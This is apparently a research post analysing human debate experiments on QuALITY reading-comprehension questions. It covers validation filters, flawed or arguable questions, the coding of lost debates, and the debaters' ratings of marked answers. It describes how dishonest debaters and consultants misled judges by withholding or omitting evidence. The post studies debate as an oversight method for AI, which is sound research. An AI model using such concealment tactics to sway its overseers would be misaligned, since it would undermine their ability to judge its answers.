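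The debaters found many more. In surveys after each debate, they rated the marked answer as no better than arguable about one time in eight, and as exactly balanced with the distractor one time in ten. For 10 per cent of the questions that passed independent validation to be evenly split, more than a third of the HARD subset would have to be evenly split before validation. A majority of fresh readers would then reject the marked answer on about 18 per cent of HARD questions, even if nobody made a mistake, but the actual figure was 10.9 per cent.

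Some arguable questions probably have one answer that most readers prefer. If 80 per cent of careful readers prefer one answer, the question has about an even chance of passing with three validators and about a one in three chance with five. A good debater could still make a respectable case for the other answer. Validators' judgements may also not be independent.

### When validators make the same choice for the same reason

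Suppose instead that on each arguable question, something leads nine in ten validators to choose the same option. Perhaps that option repeats the story's wording, or sounds more like the answer to a school test. If the favoured option is listed first on half of these questions and second on the rest, each position still gets 50 per cent of the votes overall. But 73 per cent of the questions now pass with three validators, and 59 per cent with five. In the invented example, arguable questions would make up 4.6 per cent of the debates, only slightly below the 5.6 per cent before the filter.

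QuALITY paid validators bonuses for matching the majority and replaced those who often disagreed with the writers. Both practices encouraged validators to give the same answers. A validator who thought two options were equally good would do best to choose the one others were likely to choose. If everyone did so, the vote would be unanimous and would not show their doubts.

Shared mistakes matter even more for mislabelled questions. If careful readers rarely choose a wrong answer and their mistakes are unrelated, three of them will almost never choose the same one, and the filter should remove nearly every mislabelled question. It misses those where the text misleads many people in the same way. Each validator read a long story and answered 20 questions about it, plus three further questions about each, for a total of 80 prompts on a page. Pang and colleagues estimate that this took 50 to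 60 minutes, including the reading. If 70 per cent of tired validators missed Captain Voss's log entry, all three would choose "overheating" about a third of the time, and the question would be rated among the cleanest in the dataset.

Michael and colleagues' rule was still sensible. It removes any question on which even one validator disagreed, and the 2022 experiments could include many such questions. But it also discards sound questions when a validator makes a mistake. If each validator independently agreed with the answer label on 95 per cent of sound questions, the rule would discard one sound question in seven with three validators and more than one in five with five.

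### Choosing the most tempting wrong answer

Unanimous agreement concerns a choice among four options, but each debate uses only two of them. If one of the three wrong options is defensible and the experimenter picks a distractor at random, the defensible one comes up a third of the time. Otherwise, the marked answer is paired with a plainly false one and the ambiguity disappears. An experimenter who instead picks the distractor that readers of the full text found most tempting may choose the defensible one every time. All three experiments did something like this, so they could have had up to three times as many arguable debates as random selection would have produced.

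The true factor is probably well below three, because the votes for best distractor are noisy. Pang and colleagues report typical agreement of only 0.21, not far above chance. If three validators pick among three wrong options at random, at least two will choose the same one 78 per cent of the time. With five validators, at least three will agree 63 per cent of the time. Many distractors could therefore win a majority by luck. Validators were also asked to pick the option that might tempt someone who had not read closely, which is not necessarily one that a careful reader could defend.

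Tempting wrong answers are hard to avoid, because a debate about an obviously false answer would show little about whether judges can resist a skilled liar. Irving and Askell had listed a plausible false answer among the requirements for a good test. But an option can be plausible because it is deceptive or because it is nearly right, and the votes don't show which.

Michael and colleagues' context requirement may also have favoured interpretive questions. To avoid debates that one quotation could settle, they left out questions that validators said needed only a sentence or two of the text. Such questions, like who fired first or where a ship landed, are also the least open to interpretation. The effect was probably small, since agreement about how much context a question needed was even lower, at 0.12.

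A question can pass every one of these checks and still have an arguable answer. Suppose three validators each hesitate over whether Voss feels relieved or ashamed when she docks, decide that "relieved" is slightly better, and name "ashamed" as the best distractor. All three answers count as correct, and the experimenters assign one debater to each of the two options that the validators found hard to choose between.

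## What coding the lost debates shows about their causes

A flawed question that survives the filters harms the honest debater only if it changes the verdict. To find out why judges went wrong, Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy in which the judge favoured the distractor, and tagged each with the errors that contributed. A session could receive several of the fifteen tags, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

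| Tag | Meaning | Lost debates | Lost consultancies |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bad question | False presupposition, or marked answer plainly wrong | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Focuses on semantics | Question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Correct answer is implicit | Question needs large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |
| Judge misinterpreted question | Judge misread or misunderstood the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
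| Suboptimal honest evidence use | Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge inattentiveness | Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Misled by intuition | Dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge ended too early | Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Lack of clash | Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% (5) | 0% (0) |
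| Overweights honest debater style | Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Last-minute swing | Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Honest debater lies | Honest debater said something false and was caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge bias/pathos | Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |
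| Cannot extract key evidence | Dishonest consultant kept evidence from the judge | – | 52% (13) |

The counts in brackets are inferred, because Michael and colleagues give only percentages. If 4 per cent means one debate, there were between 23 and 28 lost debates, and only 24 also fits 13 and 38 per cent. The same reasoning gives 25 lost consultancies, the only number that fits 4, 20 and 52 per cent. Both totals match the accuracy figures, since 130 of 154 debates is 84 per cent and 71 of 96 consultancies is 74 per cent.

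The 24 lost debates received 58 tags, or about 2.4 each. Most of the common tags concern what participants did. In 11 debates, the honest debater left out useful evidence from the story. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument made by the honest debater.

Judges also stopped too soon. In one debate, about a story called "The Avenger", the judge read a single round, gave the distractor a 70 per cent probability and ended the session, so neither side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues count eight debates, or 33 per cent of losses, as premature endings: six stopped after one round, and the other two stopped right after a change of mind. They suggest requiring the judge to wait one more round in these situations.

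### How many losses came from the question

The "bad question" tag covers mislabelled questions and those with a false presupposition. It applies to three lost debates and one lost consultancy. Such small counts are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates, which an exact binomial confidence interval makes explicit. For three losses out of 24, the lower limit *p*<sub>L</sub> is the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

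$$\sum_{i=3}^{24}\binom{24}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{24-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{24}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{24-i}=0.025$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of lost debates with bad questions runs from 2.7 to 32.4 per cent. For lost consultancies, where one out of 25 had a bad question, it runs from 0.1 to 20.4 per cent. Bad questions look three times as common among lost debates as among lost consultancies, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 35 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test.

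Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each loss as independent. Michael and colleagues held an average of about 1.5 debates per question and 2.9 per story, so the three debates tagged "bad question" could involve only one or two questions.

Three other tags might also indicate a problem with the question. Two of them cover questions that depend on a slight difference in meaning and questions with an implicit answer. Both kinds can still have a right answer, and QuALITY's writers were encouraged to write questions that took some inference. Adding these two tags brings the total to six losses if no debate is counted twice. The third tag, "Judge misinterpreted question", was applied to four debates. In each, the judge may have misread a clear question, or the wording may have allowed two readings and the judge picked the one the writer did not intend. In the second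 case, the question was at least partly responsible. Counting all four debates brings the total to ten.

| Tags counted as faults in the question | Lost debates | Share of losses | 95% interval at the highest count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad question | 3 | 13% | 2.7–32.4% |
| Plus semantics and implicit answers | 3 to 6 | 13–25% | 9.8–46.7% |
| Plus misinterpreted questions | 4 to 10 | 17–42% | 22.1–63.4% |

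The second column gives ranges because the tags may overlap. In the last row, for example, all the question-related tags could belong to the same four debates.

Three losses is 1.9 per cent of all 154 debates, and ten is 6.5 per cent. The record of the best judges offers a rough check on these figures. The top two reached the marked answer in all 36 debates they judged between them. If flawed questions made even a perfect judge lose 6.5 per cent of debates, a run of 36 without a loss would happen about 9 per cent of the time. At 1.9 per cent, it would happen about half the time. This only mildly favours the lower figures, because the two judges were picked out afterwards for their results, which makes a perfect record more likely, and because a judge who guesses what the question writer had in mind can win even on a flawed question.

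### Arguable questions had no tag of their own

None of the fifteen tags is for debates in which the distractor was also a reasonable answer. The "Bad question" tag applies only when the marked answer is plainly wrong or the question presupposes something false, so it doesn't cover questions that are merely arguable.

Suppose the marked answer is that Captain Voss felt relieved when she docked, but the judge decides she felt ashamed. The honest debater quoted her laugh with the dockmaster but left out an earlier line about how glad she would be to get home. The dishonest debater pointed out that she could not look the dockmaster in the eye. A coder who starts from the marked answer could reasonably choose "suboptimal honest evidence use", because of the missing line, and "misled by intuition", because the judge assumed that people avoid someone's eyes out of shame. Both tags describe something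 that happened in the debate, but neither records that a careful reader of the whole story might have agreed with the judge.

So arguable questions could account for more than the ten losses in the last row of the table, including some of the 11 blamed on the honest debater's use of evidence or the seven blamed on intuition.

The causes that coding can identify depend on the list of tags. In a later study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) coded 161 wrong verdicts by human judges who had read arguments written by AI systems. They also used QuALITY questions on which every untimed validator had chosen the marked answer, and required the validators to have rated them as unambiguous. Their tags closely resemble those of Michael and colleagues, but include none for a "bad question" or for semantics. They judged that 14 per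 cent of lost debates had an implicit correct answer, and that in 26 per cent the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Some of those questions may have been arguable or mislabelled, but without a tag for either problem, the results can't show whether such questions were absent or were coded under other tags.

The omission could matter more in that study because several people judged each question. The 953 verdicts covered 47 questions, so each question received about 20 verdicts, about ten of them in debates. One mislabelled question could have produced up to ten apparent failures, and the percentages suggest that only about 57 debates were lost.

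*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) did have a category for ambiguity in its analysis of 12 debates that an AI judge got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater won with an interpretation that suited the assigned answer. Two more losses came from poor play by the honest debater, two from an inattentive judge, one from the judge's faulty logic, and one from a dispute that nobody could settle without outside information. One half is a poor estimate for QuALITY, because the questions are different and the judge was an AI. But the category would have been useful there, because it covers losses in which a debater exploits a real ambiguity. Such losses are caused partly by the question and partly by a strategy that people who work on oversight might worry about.

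### What the coders knew

Four of the researchers did the error analysis, and all four had also debated and judged in the experiment, so some may have coded debates they had lost. Having argued about a story helps a coder because they know it well. But a debater who lost while defending the marked answer might prefer to blame the question or the judge, and one who won with the distractor might remember the arguments as fair.

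Michael and colleagues don't report how many people coded each debate or how often coders agreed. Agreement matters because several tags depend on fine judgements. A coder choosing between "judge inattentiveness" and "suboptimal honest evidence use" has to decide whether the honest debater's argument was clear enough for the judge to notice. Choosing between "bad question" and "correct answer is implicit" means deciding how large an inference a reader may make before the marked answer stops being right. There were only 24 losses, so moving the single debate tagged "correct answer is implicit" to "bad question" would raise the share of bad questions from 13 to 17 per cent.

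The coders also knew how each debate had ended and which answer the dataset recorded as correct, which makes some mistakes look more obvious than they were. Michael and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their pilot debates, where the judge took no part until the end. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing their case would be to someone who had not read the story. A coder who has the story at hand can likewise describe an argument as clear when it was clear only to people who knew the plot.

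Hindsight also makes it easy to find neglected evidence. The average human debate reveals only 3.5 per cent of the story, so almost any honest debater who loses has left out some passage that might have helped, and a coder who knows the result has a reason to look for it. The 46 per cent figure for poor use of evidence may therefore be too high, unless the coders reserved the tag for serious omissions.

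Michael and colleagues coded only the debates that honest debaters lost, so readers can't tell from the table which features made judges go wrong and which are common in debates generally. Coding the debates that judges got right would have helped. Honest debaters left out important evidence in 46 per cent of their losses. That would explain very little if they also did so in 40 per cent of their wins, but the omission would look like a real cause of defeat if the figure for wins were 10 per cent.

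The same gap affects the count of bad questions. A judge can reach the marked answer on a question that has no correct option, as happened in a debate about the story "Rx", and such a debate never enters the table. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether judges lost three out of four debates on bad questions or three out of thirty, or how many of the three losses the questions caused. Suppose judges lost three of six debates on bad questions. They would then have lost 21 of the other 148, or 14 per cent. At that rate they would have lost about one of the six even if the questions had been sound, so the flaws would account for roughly two of the three losses. The debaters' ratings of the marked answers can fill part of this gap because they cover wins as well as losses.

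A fairer test would use coders who had not taken part in the debates and give them a mixture of won and lost debates, with the verdicts and marked answers removed. They would read the story, decide which answers it supports, and only then look for mistakes in the arguments. Two people would code each debate independently. The 154 transcripts, at about 1,000 words each, would take a few days to read, and the stories would take longer.

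### Which losses involved deception

Most of the tags describe how the honest side or the judge failed. None records whether the judge believed a false statement by the dishonest debater, so the table does not directly count successful lies.

"Misled by intuition" comes closest, with seven losses. Persuasion by rhetoric and style adds up to two more, depending on how many debates fall into both categories, so together they make up 29 to 38 per cent of lost debates. The exact confidence interval for the seven alone is 13 to 51 per cent. A debater can play to a false intuition without saying anything untrue. In the Voss story, the dishonest debater might quote the captain telling her crew that the engine was overheating and leave the judge to assume that captains tell their crews the truth. This is still deceptive if the debater knows about the log entry, but a check for false statements would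 miss it.

Lies could also have contributed to losses that were given other tags. When a judge stops after one round, a false claim in the opening statement goes unanswered. When the honest debater does not engage with the opponent's case, a lie can go unchallenged for the whole debate. Michael and colleagues also mention a clear case of deception that has no tag, in which judges voted wrongly because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying.

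Two losses are tagged "honest debater lies", where the honest debater is the one assigned the marked answer. Michael and colleagues report that in a debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater chose to lie about the plot and lost because the opponent pointed this out. The opponent was labelled dishonest but was exposing a lie, which is what debate is supposed to encourage.

For debate as a method of oversight, the most troubling loss would be one in which an attentive judge believed a lie despite a good reply. The table only loosely limits how often this happened. In 11 losses, the honest debater could have used better evidence, and in nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument. Between four and 13 losses had neither problem, depending on how much these groups overlap. But bad questions and premature endings may explain some or all of those remaining losses, so the most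 troubling kind of loss could have happened in anywhere from none to about half of the lost debates. A list of each debate's tags, instead of totals for each tag, would narrow this range considerably.

The evidence of deception is clearer in consultancies. In 13 of the 25 losses, a dishonest consultant kept important evidence from the judge. Some losses instead occurred because the judge disbelieved an honest consultant. If half of the 96 consultants defended the distractor, their 40 per cent success rate would give them about 19 wins, leaving about six losses in which the consultant defended the marked answer. Withheld evidence would then have contributed to roughly two thirds of dishonest consultants' wins.

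Michael and colleagues contrast these 13 losses with the 11 debates in which the honest debater failed to use important evidence. They expect the omissions in debates to become rarer as debaters improve, and the concealment in consultancies to become worse. The difference is smaller for the judge, because in both cases the transcript lacked a passage that could have changed the verdict. The dishonest debaters had also read the story and had every reason to leave the passage out. But in a debate the honest debater can present it, and a more skilled one should do so more often. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, so only further experiments can show which side would gain more.

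## What the debaters themselves said about the marked answers

The coders looked only at debates that the honest debater had lost. After every debate, Michael and colleagues also asked both debaters, who had read the whole story, "do you think the original answer to the question is actually correct?" The debaters replied on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the marked answer was wrong, 3 meant the matter was disputable and favoured both answers equally, and 5 meant the marked answer was right. The form did not describe 2 or 4.

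Ten per cent of the debaters' ratings of the marked answer were 3s, 1 per cent were 2s and 2 per cent were 1s. The other 87 per cent were 4s and 5s, which Michael and colleagues don't separate. They also don't say how many forms they counted. If both debaters returned a form after each of the 154 human debates, there were 308 forms, and about 40 of them had a rating of 3 or lower. Those 40 ratings could come from as few as 20 debates, if both debaters gave a low rating each time, or as many as 40, if only one did.

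The debaters were well placed to assess the marked answers. They searched the story for evidence on one question at a time, saw the best passages an opponent could find and, unlike QuALITY's validators, had no bonus that depended on the rating. But when they filled in the form, they already knew who had won and which answer the dataset marked as correct.

### From the ratings to a ceiling of 92.5 per cent

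Michael and colleagues used the ratings to estimate an accuracy ceiling, the highest agreement with the marked answers that a fully informed judge could be expected to reach. This ceiling should be higher than the 89 per cent that readers of the full text reached on HARD questions, because the unanimity rule had removed the questions that validators disagreed on.

They treated each 3 as a coin flip. If a 4 or 5 counts as a certain win for the marked answer, and a 1 or 2 as a certain loss, the published percentages give

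$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.10) - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.92$$

The paper's figure is "about 92.5%". Rounding could explain the difference, since the rounded percentages fit any ceiling from about 91 to 93 per cent. The margin is wider, roughly four points either way, for an estimate covering questions of this kind in general, because the debates used only about 107 different questions.

The judges' score of 84 per cent was therefore 8.5 points below the ceiling, compared with 16 points below a perfect score. Michael and colleagues add that the true ceiling may be higher, because debaters may have been able to guess the intended answer even when they thought it was wrong. A judge who could guess the intended answer in this way would agree with the dataset more often than the story justifies.

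The ceiling could also be too high. The calculation treats a rating of 4 as certainty that the marked answer is right, but a debater who gives a 4 presumably has some doubt. If the marked answer were right in only three out of four such cases, the ceiling would fall by 2.5 percentage points for every ten per cent of ratings that were 4s.

The scale also has no clear rating for a question with no correct option. If both answers are wrong, a debater could give a 1, because the marked answer is wrong, or a 3, because the story supports each answer equally badly. The calculation counts a 1 as a certain loss and a 3 as half a loss, although the judge faces the same choice in both cases.

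### Twelve expected losses and three bad questions

A shortfall of 7.5 points over 154 debates comes to about 12 expected losses, or half of the 24 that occurred. Yet the coders tagged only three lost debates as having a bad question. Splitting the expected losses by rating shows where the two accounts part. (The total is slightly above 12 because the table uses the rounded percentages.)

| Rating of the marked answer | Share of ratings | Equivalent number of debates | Assumed loss rate | Expected losses |
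|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 or 2 | 3% | 4.6 | 100% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 15.4 | 50% | 7.7 |
| 4 or 5 | 87% | 134.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 154 | | 12.3 |

The ratings of 1 and 2 fit the coding quite well. They imply four or five losses on questions with a wrong marked answer, and the coders found three on questions that were plainly bad. With counts this small, the difference doesn't need an explanation.

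Most of the disagreement comes from the 3s, which imply about eight more losses. The coders had no tag for arguable questions, so they may have recorded these losses under other tags. For example, if the honest debater overlooked a useful passage on such a question, the coder would record the omission and the debater might still give the marked answer a 3, and both would be right.

This seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap. If it is right, the three tagged debates undercount the losses in which the question was at fault. But the dataset was not necessarily at fault in 12 losses, because the ceiling assumes an ideal judge who always follows the evidence. A real judge sometimes believes a false marked answer, which the experiment records as a success, and sometimes loses a debate on a disputable question through inattention.

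The ratings also leave many of the judges' confident errors unexplained. A good judge should be confidently "wrong" only when the marked answer is itself wrong. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up 3 per cent of the total, whereas Bowman put confident errors at 6 or 7 per cent of questions. Even if every mislabelled question led to a confident error, wrong labels would account for only about half of them.

### Guessing what the question writer meant

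The coin-flip assumption may underestimate the judges. Michael and colleagues explained to everyone how QuALITY's questions had been written, because the judges' task was to predict the writer's choice. A judge facing a disputable question could therefore consider which answer a writer was more likely to have in mind.

Judges did sometimes reason about what the question writer was thinking. At the start of a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the judge gave 55 per cent to one option partly because it seemed too clever for the writer to have invented as a distractor. The guess was right, though the judge became confident in it mainly through a long interrogation of the consultant. Such clues were rarely strong, since in 91 per cent of sessions the judge began between 45 and 55 per cent. Any further clues to the writer's thinking had to come from the debate itself.

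Let *g* be the chance that an informed judge picks the marked answer on a question rated 3, and *h* the chance on a question rated 1 or 2. The ceiling is then

$$1 - 0.10\,(1-g) - 0.03\,(1-h)$$

With *g* at one half and *h* at zero, this gives the 92 per cent above. If judges could identify the intended answer three times in four on disputable questions, and half the time on questions with a wrong marked answer, the ceiling would rise to 96 per cent and the expected losses would fall from 12 to about six. That is well within the range of three to ten losses that could be attributed to the question, based on the coders' tags.

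The two judges who reached the marked answer in all of their combined 36 debates give this idea some support. At a ceiling of 92.5 per cent, they would have missed two or three on average, and the chance of missing none is about 6 per cent. In an online comment, phone.spinning, who identifies as one of the paper's authors, says the judges were the commenter and Julian Michael, the paper's first author. Both presumably knew the rules for selecting questions well, so they may have been unusually good at guessing which answer a writer had marked. They may also just have been careful or lucky. The commenter thinks they were careful, and guesses that more careful judges could raise debate accuracy to at least 90 per cent, at which point noise in the questions would start to limit further gains.

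### Do the same questions keep losing?

Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions, originally to measure how much the outcomes varied. These repeated debates can also help check whether a few bad questions caused half the losses, without relying on anyone's opinion of the marked answers. If bad questions were the cause, debates on the same question should tend to end the same way.

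If judges are right with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome (scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong) is *p*(1 − *p*). For all human debates together it was 0.13. Now suppose that the ceiling's assumptions hold, so that judges always lose on 3 per cent of questions and lose half the time on 10 per cent. To reach 24 losses in total, they must also lose 8.7 per cent of debates on the rest. The average variance within a question should then be

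$$(0.03 \times 0) + (0.10 \times 0.25) + (0.87 \times 0.087 \times 0.913) \approx 0.094$$

The measured figure was 0.15, slightly above the overall variance instead of well below it. Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determined who won.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a few hopeless questions kept producing losses. At most about 48 questions had more than one debate, so sampling error alone gives the expected figure a margin of about 0.055 either way, and the measured 0.15 is right at the edge of that margin. The comparison is also poor at detecting disputable questions, because if their outcomes are effectively random, they will vary from one debate to the next.

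### How role and outcome could colour the ratings

Debaters who have just lost have a reason to call a question disputable. It excuses an honest debater who failed to defend the marked answer, and it lets a dishonest debater feel that the distractor deserved more credit. Winners have less need of an excuse. An honest winner would probably like to think that the correct answer won. Some dishonest winners would be proud of having persuaded the judge of a false answer, while others might half believe it after building the case for it.

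Excuses from losing debaters could, in principle, account for every low rating, but excuses from honest debaters alone could not. Only 24 honest debaters lost, so if there were 308 forms, at least 16 of the 40 ratings of 3 or below came from someone else. Another 130 debaters lost while defending the distractor.

A moderate bias would change the ceiling noticeably. Suppose that losers gave a 3 on 15 per cent of forms and winners on 5 per cent, which averages to the published 10 per cent. If the winners were right, and the 1s and 2s stayed the same, the ceiling would be 94.5 per cent and the expected number of losses would be between eight and nine.

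There may also have been pressure in the other direction, because debaters had learned which answer the dataset recorded as correct by the time they filled in the form, and some probably deferred to it. A debater with doubts about Voss's feelings might see "relieved" marked as correct and decide that it was the better reading all along. The form put the word "correct" in quotation marks, which may have encouraged a little scepticism. The published totals don't show which pressure was stronger.

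Bias could also help explain why the ratings were lower than the unanimity filter would suggest. If validators had answered independently, only about 1 per cent of the debates should have been on evenly split questions, yet 13 per cent of the ratings were 3 or below. But the tasks were different, since validators only had to lean the same way to count as unanimous, while a debater watched somebody make the best available case for each of two options.

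Debating may therefore expose ambiguity that the validators missed. A debater might notice that Voss's laugh with the dockmaster comes just after he has mentioned her old ship, and that it could be nervous. But debating may also make a clear question seem ambiguous. If a skilled opponent explained the laugh away, a debater could give a 3 to a question that no fresh reader would find difficult. Since both effects would lower the ratings, the 13 per cent isn't a straightforward estimate of how many flawed questions got through the filter.

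### A test that would separate the explanations

The most useful analysis would be to count how often the honest debater lost at each rating, separately for ratings given by honest and dishonest debaters.

| If this is the main explanation | Honest debater's losses on questions rated 3 | Source of the ratings of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are evenly balanced and judges can't guess the intended answer | About half, whoever gave the rating | Winners and losers alike |
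| Judges usually recover the marked answer | Close to the overall 16%, whoever gave the rating | Winners and losers alike |
| Losers are making excuses | High when the honest debater gave the rating, low when the dishonest one did | Mostly losers |

The ratings need to be split by role because losing debaters may make excuses. If they do, honest debaters will give 3s when they lose, which will make disputable questions seem to cause honest defeats. Dishonest debaters will give 3s mostly in debates that the honest side won, which will suggest the opposite. Pooling the two groups' ratings would hide this pattern.

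There are probably enough debates for a rough answer. If 15 debates were on questions rated 3 and judges had a 50% chance of losing each one, they would usually lose between 4 and 11. If they lost at the overall rate, they would usually lose 5 or fewer.

A 3 for the marked answer deserves more weight when it comes from an honest debater who won, because that debater has no loss to excuse. So does a 5 from a dishonest debater who won, because that debater is in effect saying that the judge chose a wrong answer. The same form asked debaters to rate how accurately each side had represented the facts of the story, but Michael and colleagues don't report the results. If both debaters in a debate the honest side lost rated the marked answer 5 and the dishonest side's accuracy as poor, that would be much better evidence of a successful lie than any of the coders' tags.

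Debaters also rated the story's evidence for each answer, from "nothing to latch onto" to "clear and convincing". If they rated both answers high, the question was probably substantively arguable, whereas if they rated both low, it was more likely to be underspecified. A 3 for the marked answer can occur in both cases.

No one seems to have published an analysis of the ratings by question, role or outcome. Michael and colleagues released the code for their debating platform and a dataset for training models. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) also deposited *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* in New York University's archive as a single 19.41 MB compressed file. The catalogue entry repeats the paper's abstract but does not list the file's contents, so it is unclear whether the file includes the survey forms.

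New readers could resolve part of the dispute without the forms by reading the roughly 54 stories used in the human debates and rating the debated options blind. They would have no loss to excuse and would not have been through several rounds of attempts to persuade them.

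## Individual debates on flawed or arguable questions

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of nine debates and seven consultancies between people. They picked six of the sixteen to illustrate particular points and drew the other ten at random. The stories are in the public domain, so anyone can compare the verdicts with them. The transcripts are too few to show how often anything happens, but they do show what a "win" or a "loss" can consist of.

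### "Rx": two wrong answers

In *Rx* (Nourse, 1957), a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor go to treat the emperor of a hostile planet. The question asked for the two doctors' specialties. The answer marked correct was "Unknown" and the distractor was "Blood, Brain". Both are wrong, because Nourse writes that the Red and Green services represent "the ancient Earthly arts of medicine and surgery" and calls the Green Doctor "the surgeon". When the Red Doctor suggests operating on the emperor, the Green Doctor declines because this is a medical case.

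The debater assigned the distractor first told the judge that neither answer was correct, quoting the line about medicine and surgery as evidence. The debater then argued that a careless question writer might have thought the Red Doctor specialized in blood, because he runs blood tests and puts the emperor on a drip. The debater admitted that the evidence for "brain" was sparser.

In an opening statement written at the same time, the debater who was assigned the marked answer claimed that the doctors had no specialties and split their tasks equally. In the next round, the opponent showed that this was false by quoting the Green Doctor's refusal to take the case. The judge, who was "deeply confused" by this point, reasoned that if "Blood, Brain" was wrong then "Unknown" won by default, and gave "Unknown" a probability of 60 per cent.

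By the study's definitions, the honest debater won, although the "dishonest" debater had told the judge the truth in the first sentence and the "honest" one had denied it. The "dishonest" debater's candour even hurt their case, because once "Blood, Brain" was ruled out, the judge had only one option left. Michael and colleagues assigned answers to the debaters, instead of letting them choose their own as Irving and colleagues had proposed, to ensure that one defended a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In "Rx", this failed because of a flaw in the dataset.

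The study counts this debate as a success, which adds about two thirds of a percentage point to the judges' accuracy, but the judge doesn't seem to have learned what the doctors specialised in. The judge closed by saying that the lack of evidence about the Green Doctor's specialty pointed towards "Unknown", although the transcript contained such evidence. If the judge had put 60 per cent on the other answer, the study would have recorded a dishonest win, even though the judge would have been no worse informed.

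Under the study's rule for choosing questions, every QuALITY validator who read all of "Rx" must have picked "Unknown". If none of the four options mentioned medicine and surgery, even a validator who knew the right answer might have picked "Unknown" as the closest option to "none of these".

### "The Cool War": what the consultant left out

After the debate about "The Cool War", the judge was almost certain that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats. After the human consultancy, another judge gave 60 per cent to the distractor, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov does tell the Cubans that his side favours such trouble, so perhaps the question was arguable and the second judge just favoured the other answer.

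The story makes this unlikely. In *The Cool War* (Fetler, 1963), Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice before he asks what ammunition they need. When an embassy official calls one item in the order too risky, Pashkov answers that it "will fall to local authorities by tomorrow". He plans to give the Cubans just enough to keep them in town. He also has his men steal a car off the street, although the embassy has cars to spare, and he leaves the invoice on its front seat. He expects the police to have the goods by the next day, so he is not counting on the goods to harm the United States. His line about disturbances is a sales pitch to two strangers, one of whom is holding a revolver.

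The distractor has slightly more support than the transcripts suggest. Pashkov tells the official that he wants no Russian brands, and the official boasts that when people get caught with American goods, the Americans get the blame. A dishonest debater could have argued that framing the Cubans was a way of making trouble for the Americans, but neither the debater nor the consultant thought of this. Even so, a careful reader would choose the marked answer.

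The consultant was defending a false answer to a reasonably good question, almost entirely with genuine quotations. The third speech included Pashkov pocketing the invoice, and the fourth mentioned his wish to keep the Cubans in town, so the judge saw two pieces of the frame-up but had no reason to connect them. When the judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would quote, the consultant offered the report of the Cubans' arrest. The quotation ran out of space just before the line in which the Cubans complain that a Russian framed them. The judge then asked for a plot summary, and it left out both the arrest and the planted invoice.

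This looks like deception by omission. The consultant may have run short of characters by accident, but had several more speeches to supply the missing line. The behaviour also fits advice from the study's feedback sessions, where participants said that a dishonest consultant asked for opposing evidence can deny that there is any, or can do well by seeming to comply.

The judge, however, read the available evidence fairly. Sixty per cent was a modest conclusion to draw from eleven speeches that all pointed one way, and the judge noted when voting that the consultant might be hiding something. The loss came from a consultant misleading a cautious judge by about ten points, not from a label error. The study records the result as it would if the judge had been certain.

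In the debate, the dishonest debater also quoted the theft of the invoice, because the judge had insisted on seeing that whole passage. The quote did not help the distractor. In the same round, the opponent had quoted Pashkov leaving the invoice in the stolen car.

### "Muck Man": a clue from the question and a gap in the quotations

The "Muck Man" consultancy was about the primary benefit of becoming a changeling, a person whose body doctors have adapted to life on another planet. The consultant argued for the distractor, superhuman powers. The answer marked correct was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

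The judge initially gave the marked answer a 55 per cent chance of being right, based on guesses about the question's writer and not on the story. The answer seemed too clever for a distractor, and the judge thought nobody would have asked the question if the more obvious answer were right.

The consultant soon erased this small early lead, and after five speeches the judge was at 75 per cent for superhuman powers. A gap in the quoted text then reversed this trend. Each quotation carries numbers showing its position in the story, so a judge can tell where text is missing between two quotations. The judge asked the consultant to fill in one gap, and the consultant supplied the words on either side but skipped seven in the middle. The judge asked again for the passage "COMPLETELY". The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".

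Superhuman powers can't have been much of an attraction, then, and the story later describes a law that let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings. The judge moved to 90 per cent confidence in the marked answer and stayed there.

The question is still somewhat arguable, because it doesn't specify who benefits. The hero is a biologist whom a company has framed for theft, and he wants a changeling's body to study alien eggs and perhaps cause the company some trouble. The consultant appealed to these motives at the end, but the judge dismissed the appeal as semantics and decided the question was about changelings in general. That reading is more natural, but the wording doesn't require it, and a fair-minded person could have taken the question to be about the hero and lost.

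### Losses that need no label error

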